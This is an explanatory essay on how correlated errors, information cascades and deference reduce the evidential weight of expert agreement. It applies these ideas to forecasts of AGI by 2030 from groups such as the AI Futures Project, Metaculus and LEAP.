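If experts' errors correlate at 0.3, the average of 100 experts is only slightly more accurate than the average of three independent ones. Its typical error is 55% of a single expert's, compared with 10% if the 100 were independent. Five groups whose errors correlate at 0.6 provide about as much evidence as one and a half independent groups.

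Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) note in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* that one more correlated expert usually adds very little. Doubling a pool of 100 experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 raises the effective number of experts only from 3.26 to 3.29. Adding one equally accurate outsider to the original 100, with errors unrelated to theirs, would raise it to 4.26. But this requires giving the outsider nearly a quarter of the total weight, and a simple average of all 101 would give them about 1%.

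Economic forecasting has a long enough record to measure these correlations. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, studied a quarterly survey of US professional forecasters that began in 1968 and has averaged 38 participants. For forecasts up to four quarters ahead, the errors correlated at 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and at 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. Even at the lower end of each range, averaging 38 forecasters is only as accurate as averaging about 1.2 independent ones for growth and 1.7 for inflation. For the shortest growth forecasts, averaging five forecasters reduces the mean squared error by 16% compared with using one, and averaging 15 reduces it by only 18.5%.

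The economists tended to expect too much growth when a recession was starting, most of all at the beginning of the pandemic, which no forecaster could have predicted from economic data. A surprise like that pushes everyone's error in the same direction, so some correlation is unavoidable. A high ρ doesn't show that the economists copied each other or were lazy.

Real experts aren't all equally correlated with one another, but Diebold and colleagues prove that the variance formula still gives the average performance of groups of a given size if σ² is the average variance and ρ is the average covariance divided by σ². The formula can't be used to tell which particular group of five would do best.

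### Agreement and shared error

A more common mistake is to treat the correlation between people's answers as the correlation between their errors. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) gives published correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. These are correlations between judgements, and good judges ought to agree because they are judging the same thing. Suppose that the variance of patients' true risks is four times the variance of doctors' errors, and that the errors are independent. The doctors' estimates will still correlate at 0.8. Anyone who put that 0.8 into the formula would count 100 doctors as only 1.2 independent ones, even though all 100 make independent errors.

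Experts can also disagree without being independent. Broomell and Budescu model experts who each weigh the same pieces of information and then add their own random error. Estimates become more alike if the pieces of information correlate or the experts weigh them similarly, and less alike if their random errors are larger. A panel can therefore look diverse because its members use different evidence, or because several of them are careless.

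To separate shared errors from justified agreement, you need to know the right answers to many similar questions. Growth forecasts have a record of this kind that goes back more than 50 years. For an event that has never happened, ρ, the correlation between forecasters' errors, has to be an educated guess, and the formula is most useful for showing how much the result depends on that guess. Twenty forecasters count as about seven independent ones if ρ is 0.1, and as fewer than two if it is 0.6.

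### Information cascades

When people rely on the same evidence, their errors are correlated even if they never communicate. When people can see each other's choices, they may also stop contributing evidence of their own. In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee illustrated this with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. People start out thinking that A is very slightly more likely to be the better one. Of 100 diners, 99 have private information in favour of B, but the one with information in favour of A chooses first and goes to A. The second diner's information favours B and cancels out the first diner's, so the second diner falls back on the initial belief and also goes to A. Everyone else then does the same.

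An information cascade occurs when someone's best choice, after seeing what others did, is to do the same regardless of their own information. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) named this process in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*.

Suppose a thousand people choose in turn between A and B. A is correct, but at the start both options seem equally likely to everyone. Each person has a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and can see all earlier choices but not the signals behind them. When the evidence is evenly balanced, they follow their own signal.

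1. The first person's signal happens to be wrong, so she chooses B.
2. The second person's signal is also wrong, and he chooses B too.
3. The third person's signal correctly points to A. But she can work out that the first two both had signals for B, and two signals outweigh one, so she chooses B.
4. The fourth person knows that the third would have chosen B whatever her signal was, so her choice tells him nothing. He is in the same position as she was, and also chooses B.

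Of the 998 people after the first two, about 700 will have signals for A, and all 998 will choose B.

If the first two people choose differently, their signals cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first. Each pair therefore has a 49% chance (0.7²) of starting a correct cascade and a 9% chance (0.3²) of starting a wrong one; otherwise, no cascade starts. About 16% of cascades are therefore wrong (0.09 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09)). A cascade has a 93% chance of starting within the first three pairs.

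An observer who sees 1,000 people choose B should therefore be about 84% confident in B, the same as if only two people had chosen it. If all 1,000 had announced their signals, the majority would almost certainly have been right. Each person makes the best choice they can with what they know, but the group learns nothing more after the second person. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a complete blockage of learning.

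Cascades are also fragile because they rest on so little evidence. If someone published one extra signal for A, as reliable as everyone else's, the next person with a signal for A would find the evidence evenly balanced and choose A, and learning would start again. It therefore helps if experts publish their reasons as well as their conclusions, so that later people can weigh the evidence directly.

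The example depends on people having only two options. Someone who gives a probability or a date can move slightly from the last person's answer, and the size of the move reveals something about their own information. Complete cascades should therefore be rarer among people who publish numerical forecasts. A milder version can still occur if forecasters stay close to a well-known estimate because they assume others had good reasons for it.

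### Experiments on seeing other people's answers

In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested what happens when people see each other's estimates. They asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as how long the border between Switzerland and Italy is, and paid them for accuracy. The students answered each question five times. Between rounds, some saw their group's average estimate, some saw every estimate, and some saw neither.

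The estimates of students who saw other people's answers converged, but their groups' averages did not become substantially more accurate. As the range of estimates narrowed, the truth was more often near its edge or outside it. The students also became more confident. Someone who saw only the final answers might reasonably have trusted this confident consensus more than the scattered first answers, which were about as accurate.

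The students exchanged only numbers, but experts usually also exchange reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that discussion gives each person more sources while making people's sources more alike. Suppose five engineers each measure a tower's height with independent errors, so their effective number is five. If they share their measurements and each reports the average, their errors become identical and the effective number drops to one. But each engineer is now as accurate as all five were together. The effective number measures how much you gain by asking more people, not how likely those people are to be right.

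Readers often don't check where a consensus came from. In four experiments, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (*The Illusion of Consensus*, 2019) compared a true consensus, which came from independent primary sources, with a false one, in which all the reports relied on a single primary source. Participants were equally confident in both, even right after saying that a true consensus was more believable.

In *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus* (2022), Saoirse Connor Desai and colleagues investigated why people struggle to tell a true consensus, whose sources are independent, from a false one, whose sources rely on the same evidence. They suspected that readers of the true consensus weren't sure its sources were independent. When the experimenters made this clearer, participants were better at telling the two apart. Part of the problem may therefore be how people report evidence. Journalists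 who cite an institute seldom mention that it used the same dataset as other institutes cited that week.

It is sometimes reasonable to be impressed by repetition. If four journalists looked for the best available expert and all chose the same one, their choice is some evidence that the expert is good. Philosophers disagree about how strong this kind of evidence is.

### What a follower adds

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once you know the guru's opinion, learning that one follower or a thousand share it gives you no more reason to believe it, because they would share it whether it was true or false. How much their agreement should change your confidence depends on the ratio between the probability that they would agree if the guru were right and the probability that they would agree if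 the guru were wrong. Here both are 100%, so the ratio is 1 and your confidence shouldn't change.

According to Goldman, a second expert's agreement adds some evidence as long as that person is more likely to accept the first expert's claim when it is true than when it is false. This doesn't require the experts to be completely independent.

David Coady replied in *When Experts Disagree* (2006) that someone who can't judge a claim can still judge who is reliable. If a patient who knows no medicine chose her surgeon carefully, her trust in the surgeon's opinion is evidence that the surgeon is competent, and so indirectly evidence for the opinion. Jennifer Lackey made a related argument in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013). If a follower watches for signs that a source is unreliable and would abandon the source if she found them, her agreement adds some evidence even if all her beliefs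 on the subject come from that source.

Suppose a careful follower would reject 20% of a leader's false claims and 5% of the true ones. The follower's agreement is then 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or 1.19, times as likely if the claim is true. If you initially gave the claim a 50% chance of being true, one such follower's agreement would raise that to 54%. Ten who had checked the leader separately would raise it to 85%. But if all ten trusted the leader because of the same prize or the same famous prediction, their agreement would be little more evidence than one follower's. Coady's reply therefore still depends on independence, in this case in how the followers judged the leader's reputation. And if you already knew the leader's record as well as the followers did, their trust would add nothing.

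Goldman is right about the followers he describes, but, as Coady and Lackey argue, many real followers are more careful. In practice, it helps to find out what would have changed the followers' minds. If a respected forecaster moved a prediction by ten years and everyone who cites that forecaster did the same that week, the followers probably weren't checking much.

### Shared data and shared assumptions

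People can agree because they know something, but also by coincidence, because they share a prejudice, or because their careers depend on it. In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), Boaz Miller argued that knowledge is the best explanation when three conditions hold. The people who agree must mean the same thing by their words and share basic standards of evidence, since otherwise they may only appear to agree. Several different kinds of evidence must seem to support their view. And they must be socially diverse, for instance in their politics or in whether they work for companies or universities, which makes a common interest or prejudice a less likely explanation.

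The first condition conflicts with the other two. People who share standards of evidence can also share a mistake in those standards, but experts with nothing in common wouldn't be answering the same question. A scientific consensus should therefore be judged by whether the things the experts share are sound, not by whether the experts are completely independent.

Suppose 20 engineers separately calculate that a bridge will hold, and all of them use the supplier's figure for the steel's strength. If there is a 10% chance that this figure is badly wrong, and the bridge would then collapse, we can't be more than 90% confident that it will hold, however good their calculations are. If several laboratories had tested the steel and reduced that chance to 0.1%, the limit would be 99.9%. The engineers all rely on one figure in both cases, but this is much safer when the figure has been well tested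 than when everyone has simply accepted it from the supplier.

The 20 reports look the same either way, so a reader has to look beyond their conclusions. One check is to ask each engineer how the answer would change if the steel were a third weaker. If all 20 bridges would then fall, another 20 calculations wouldn't help, and someone should test the steel. Another check is to look for someone who reached the same conclusion without using the figure, say by loading a similar bridge until it broke. Forecasters can share both sound evidence and an untested assumption, as when AI forecasters all read the same sound measurements and all assume that the trend in them will continue. We can check the measurements today, but we can't fully test the assumption without waiting to see whether the trend continues.

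## Is there an expert consensus on 2030, and how independent is it?

A writer who reports a consensus on 2030 might mean that AI forecasters agree AGI is possible by then, that they agree it is likely, or only that their forecast dates have moved earlier. We need to know which of these is meant before asking how independent the forecasters are.

| Forecasters | Target | Chance by about 2030 | Median date |
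|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 1% | Between 2050 and 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | HLMI | 10–20% | 2047 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AGI, strictly defined | Under 20% | Late 2050s |
| Samotsvety, 2023 | AI that can pass for a well-informed person | 31% | 2041 |
| Metaculus, 2026 | "General AI" | 25–50% | October 2032 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Under 50% | About mid-2033 |
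| Todd, October 2026 | Transformative AI, if there is no major pause | About 40% | Early 2030s |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | The same as Lifland | Over 50% | About mid-2029 |
| Heads of AI companies, 2025–2026 | Seldom defined | Seldom given | 2027–2030 |

The dates for Lifland and Kokotajlo combine two posts by the AI Futures Project. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Lifland's median as of January 2026 as January 2035 and Kokotajlo's as December 2030. In April, the project moved both about a year and a half earlier.

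Only Kokotajlo and the company heads seem to think that AGI by 2030 is more likely than not, so there is no consensus that it is likely. Many more forecasters think it is possible, but how many depends on how high a chance counts as "possible". Most of the forecasters in the table give it at least a 10% chance. The tournament's superforecasters don't, and LEAP's experts may not either, since they gave about a 20% chance by 2039, which is only about 7% by the end of 2030 if spread evenly over the years. If the threshold is 25%, the surveyed researchers would be excluded too.

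The wording of the question also matters. In the 2023 survey, the average chance of HLMI arriving by 2031 was 20%. But according to 80,000 Hours, the median researcher gave only a 5% chance that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033, even though HLMI would have to be able to do that job and every other.

The best-supported claim is that forecast dates have moved earlier. Todd's review for 80,000 Hours found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years. But groups can all shorten their estimates and still disagree by decades, and several forecasts moved later again during 2025.

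So there is some agreement, mostly on the weaker claims. These questions help to establish how much an agreement of this kind is worth:

1. Are the forecasters predicting the same event?
2. Whom does the count include, and who chose to take part?
3. What evidence does each forecast use?
4. Do the same people appear in several groups?
5. Do the forecasts change at the same time, and in response to what?
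6. What do the forecasters gain from a particular answer?
7. Would they have agreed even if the claim were false?

The table already answers the question about events, since its targets range from passing as a well-informed person to beating top professionals.

### Who gets counted

Experts on a subject are often people who already believed it was important. A reader of Clarke's *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022) gave the example of philosophers of religion. About 70% of them accept or lean towards theism, compared with 16% of all philosophers in the same survey. These specialists know the arguments best, but believers are also more likely to choose the speciality. Similarly, someone who expects AGI soon has more reason to work on it, write about it or answer a question on Metaculus.

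Whether experts seem to agree can depend on who is counted. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* places the current debate between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and attributes later dates to people who expect today's methods to fail. That range may be accurate for people who argue about timelines online, but the median forecast among LEAP's experts falls outside it, at 2050, even assuming AGI arrives this century. Collections of dated forecasts also leave out people who think AGI is far off and see no point in naming a year.

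### Tracing forecasts to their evidence

Many recent forecasts use the same few sources. The table below marks a forecast's use of a source as "documented" only if someone has stated it. "Unconfirmed" means the forecasters may well have used the source, but nobody has said so.

| Forecast | METR's measurements | Epoch AI's data | AI Futures Project's work | AI companies' statements or figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
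| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Documented | Documented | Its own model | Documented |
| Todd, October 2026 | Documented | Unconfirmed | Documented | Documented |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Documented | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Documented |
| LEAP, spring 2026 | Panellists also forecast METR's results | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Metaculus, 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
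| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Too early | Unconfirmed | Too early | Unconfirmed |
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | Too early | Unconfirmed | Too early | Unconfirmed |

METR's time horizons matter most. In April the AI Futures Project called them "the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation". If they proved badly misleading, the project, Todd, and Whitfill and colleagues would all have to revise their dates. Each forecast that extrapolates METR's trend therefore adds little evidence for a reader who has already taken the trend into account.

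Still, METR's chart can't be the whole explanation for early dates. Kokotajlo's median was already 2030 in November 2020, more than four years before METR published the chart. Seeing the chart also doesn't lead everyone to the same date. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panellists about METR's time horizons and AGI in the same survey, and the experts' median date for AGI was still 2050.

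The AI Futures Project's three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, are less independent than their similar dates suggest. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that each method only helps to estimate how capable AI must be to count as an automated coder. The same model then calculates when AI will reach that level, using the same assumptions about the growth of computing power, so an error in those assumptions would shift all three dates together.

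An unpublished evaluation of AI's research taste, which P-Zero Research was preparing, also influenced two of the three forecasters. It led Lifland to raise two of his estimates and influenced Halstead's as well. Kokotajlo left his unchanged because they were already about as high.

### The same people in several groups

The clearest overlap is Eli Lifland, who has worked with both Samotsvety and the AI Futures Project, so early dates from the two groups aren't separate findings. Todd handles this well in his review by mentioning the *AI 2027* forecast under Samotsvety rather than counting it as a sixth group.

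There are several other overlaps. Todd reviews other people's forecasts, publishes his own and sits on the LEAP panel. Wiblin's reviews come from the organisation Todd co-founded. Ajeya Cotra wrote the best-known forecast of 2020 and now works at METR, whose measurements other forecasters use. The Forecasting Research Institute ran both the 2022 tournament and LEAP.

Forecasters who are in contact with each other don't always agree. Redwood Research's post on Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 acknowledges comments or discussion from Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland, among others, and gives the prediction only about a 6% chance of coming true.

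The AI Futures Project has published a history of how its members changed their minds. In 2021 Lifland's median was 2060, partly because he assumed that people in AI safety were biased towards short timelines or selected for them. By mid-2024 it was 2035. He no longer remembers exactly why he moved it that year, but thinks it was at least partly because he was spending time around people with shorter timelines. Kokotajlo moved his own median from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic.

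The influence continued in 2026. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied that the gain from AI coding tools was doubling every 3.6 months, but Kokotajlo assumed a doubling time of five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. In his simple model, deferring to them put the full automation of coding 21 months away instead of 15.

Kokotajlo was probably wise to listen to Lifland and Greenblatt, but averaging all three forecasters' dates partly counts Lifland's and Greenblatt's opinions twice.

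Forecasters also describe their views relative to one another's. One forecaster, commenting on the AI Futures Project's April update, first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland. After working through his numbers more carefully, he decided he was close to Lifland on both main milestones. His correction is a reason to ask forecasters for their reasoning as well as their dates.

### Dates that change together

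Forecasts that look separate have also changed at about the same time:

| Median | Early 2025 | Late 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AGI | 2027 | 2030 | About mid-2029 |
| Lifland, AGI | 2031 | 2035 | About mid-2033 |
| Metaculus, general AI | April 2030 | June 2033 | October 2032 |

All three forecasts moved later by three or four years during 2025 and then moved earlier in 2026. People who follow the same news should react at the same time, so this doesn't prove that anyone copied anyone else. Lifland attributes his changes to corrections to the group's model, its later results and "downlift", presumably METR's finding that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Kokotajlo said in November 2025 that events were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. On Metaculus, part of the change came from months passing without general AI.

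Changes that new public evidence can't explain are more informative. For example, Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he requires of an automated coder based on his impression of a single model. That cut would be better supported if other forecasters had already made it than if they made it soon afterwards without giving reasons.

### Deference and Platt's law

In October 2022, Sam Clarke wrote that he suspected few of the people who reported AI timelines had worked them out for themselves, and that everything the community knew might come from the same ten or so people. If so, people who kept hearing the same date would become too confident in it. He suggested that people say whose view they were relying on, as in "I just defer to Ajeya's timelines", instead of only giving a year.

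In 2018, one of Clarke's readers tried to trace such a belief. More than a dozen people had told him that AI would soon reach a particular ability. They believed it because intelligent people they trusted had said so. He asked some of those trusted people, and they had heard it from others and from Demis Hassabis. The dozen people's agreement therefore added little evidence beyond Hassabis's own opinion. Hassabis was right, and AI reached that ability about a year later.

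Clarke also helped to survey 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people discuss AI timelines. *Deference on AI timelines* reports that, when asked whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most, respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra. Cotra's 2020 report centred on the 2050s, a date that Astral Codex Ten no longer considers plausible. If that judgement is right, everyone who adopted the report's date made the same mistake, though twenty of them would have looked like a consensus.

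The survey is a rough guide, because anyone could answer it and people may not like to admit that they have no view of their own. One of Clarke's readers thought it showed whom people claim to defer to. People may also defer without realising it. Another reader pointed out that when an expert gives a date along with technical reasons, listeners may think the reasons persuaded them when the expert's reputation did.

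Forecasters could also agree because they all choose dates about the same distance into the future. "Platt's law" is the observation that people tend to predict advanced AI about 30 years from the time of the forecast. Eliezer Yudkowsky used it against Cotra's forecast in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. The essay begins with Hans Moravec, who in 1988 projected strong AI for about 2010, 22 years ahead. If Platt's law held, forecasters would agree in any given year whatever the state of the technology, so their agreement wouldn't be evidence about when advanced AI will arrive.

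The law doesn't fit recent forecasts. The average predicted wait for HLMI in AI Impacts' surveys was 45 years in 2016, 38 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and about 17 in December 2024, so it shrank by about 28 years in eight and a half. Kokotajlo's predicted wait for AGI fell from about 52 years in 2018 to ten in late 2020 and about three in April 2026. These forecasters may still be wrong, but they haven't just been repeating the same comfortable number of years.

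### How dates change as people repeat them

Even if experts chose their dates independently, a summary may make their uncertain forecasts look like a consensus. In his review, Todd concluded that AGI before 2030 was "within the range of expert opinion, even if many disagree", and that none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable. A person or a program could repeat only the first half of that conclusion and add that every group had shortened its estimates. Both statements would be true, but readers could be left believing that experts were converging on 2030.

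The review's chart carries the same risk. Its caption describes the Metaculus forecast for AGI falling, over four years, from 50 years away to five. Someone who read only the caption would miss Todd's note further down, in text updated in February 2026, that the forecast date had moved two years later over the past year.

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project complained that articles in the Guardian, the Independent and other outlets had misreported its change of view. Several articles compared 2027, the year the team had once thought most likely, with the median from a new model. They also presented the dates on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, although the site used Lifland's estimates by default. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved back about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030.

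An early-2026 summary on the news site The Gentle Light moved autonomous coding to the early 2030s and gave 2034 as a possible date for superintelligence. The coding date fits Lifland's median at the time (early 2032) but not Kokotajlo's (late 2029). On 12 October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034, but later in the article 2034 is the date for superintelligence.

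By then the January news was also out of date. In April Kokotajlo had moved his dates earlier, and on 16 August the AI Futures Project had published another update. The 2034 date should be compared with his April median for AGI, about mid-2029, which makes the headline about five years too late. The April figure most people quote, mid-2028, is his median for a different milestone, the automated coder. The headline also says he moved his date later, when his latest changes had made it earlier.

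### Agreement among sceptics

Agreement among sceptics needs the same checks. Voss presents Kokotajlo's supposed delay alongside several sceptics, which makes doubt about AGI look widespread and current, but much of the material is old. François Chollet's complaint that language models had set AGI back by five to ten years dates from 2024, though people were sharing it again in October 2026. Voss also cites a January 2025 remark by Gary Marcus, the AAAI survey from March 2025 and a December 2025 prediction by the hardware researcher Tim Dettmers.

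They also don't all predict the same thing. Chollet and Marcus criticise current methods, and Dettmers expects AI progress to stall by 2027. Apart from the mistaken 2034, nobody in the article gives a year for AGI. The critics could be right about language models even if researchers found a better method next year.

Articles and forum posts often cite the AAAI survey's finding that 76% of researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. These citations all repeat the result of one survey, so they aren't independent evidence. A commenter on the forum post *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* also points out that many people who call something unlikely still give it a chance of 10% or more. If the 76% gave scaling a 15% chance on average and the rest gave it 60%, the average across all respondents would be about 26%, which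 is a serious possibility.

According to Voss's summary, the surveyed researchers also pointed to diminishing returns from hardware and data. In the body of the article, however, the hardware argument is Dettmers's. A reader of the summary could easily mistake his argument for the opinion of hundreds of researchers.

Dettmers's argument is still useful because it uses different evidence from the rest. He calculates that one new generation of Nvidia chips tripled performance for 1.7 times the power, while the next raised performance only 2.5 times, again for 1.7 times the power, and needed twice the chip area. Performance per unit of power therefore rose by about 76% and then by 47%. A slowdown in chips is a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of language models, though these figures don't show that progress will stall by 2027.

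### Would they have agreed anyway?

People can agree because of their motives without being dishonest. Company heads and career advisers both gain if AGI seems close, and a commentator known for doubting AI has a reputation to protect. They would face these pressures whether AGI were three years away or thirty, so their statements are weaker evidence of when it will arrive.

The AI Futures Project uses this kind of reasoning in a footnote to its April update. It argues that if nobody at the AI companies thought they could build an automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to think they wouldn't. Some researchers do expect it, and the team counts that as evidence in favour.

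That is correct, but the evidence is probably weak. Thousands of people work at these companies, so some of them would probably expect success whether or not it was coming. Suppose there is a 99% chance of finding employees who expect it if an automated coder will arrive by 2029, and a 90% chance if it won't. Finding them favours the early date by only 1.1 to 1, whereas finding none would have counted against it by 10 to 1.

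Forecasters who extrapolate trends face a similar problem. If progress were going to slow after 2030 and delay AGI until 2050, METR's chart could look much as it does today, and many of the same forecasters would still expect AGI around 2030. Their agreement can be a reasonable response to the evidence so far and still add very little to what we know about whether the trend will last.

### What would make agreement more convincing

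Forecasters could write down their dates before discussing them or seeing anyone else's. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' answers moved closer together as participants talked, so their final answers overstate how much they agreed independently. Publishing both the early and the final dates would show readers what the discussion changed.

Forecasters could also separate their own conclusion from their final view, which may take other people's opinions into account. A few already do something like this. The AI Futures Project publishes its model's output alongside its members' adjusted dates. The commentator who replied to Ord's *Broad Timelines* says that deferring to other experts wouldn't push his dates much later.

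Experts' published reasons would help test the links that are still unconfirmed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of LEAP's first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation in total. Researchers could count how many explanations mention METR, Epoch AI or a well-known forecaster, and check whether the experts who mention them give earlier dates.

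Openness about the questions also matters. One early LEAP question asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The answers were easy to mistake for probabilities. A panellist who expects 30% of colleagues to choose "rapid" might be certain that most will choose "moderate", so the 30% isn't the chance of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report after outsiders pointed out the mistake, according to the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

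Giving forecasters different data would help most in testing whether their agreement is independent. An institute could randomly divide a panel into three groups and give one METR's time-horizon data, another only figures on revenue and business adoption, and the third only tests of AI on long, open-ended work. All the panellists would forecast the same event before talking to each other. Most would already know METR's data, so the separation wouldn't be perfect. But if all three groups chose dates near 2030, their agreement would be much harder to explain by a shared source. If only the group given METR's data did, we would know that the consensus rested on that data.
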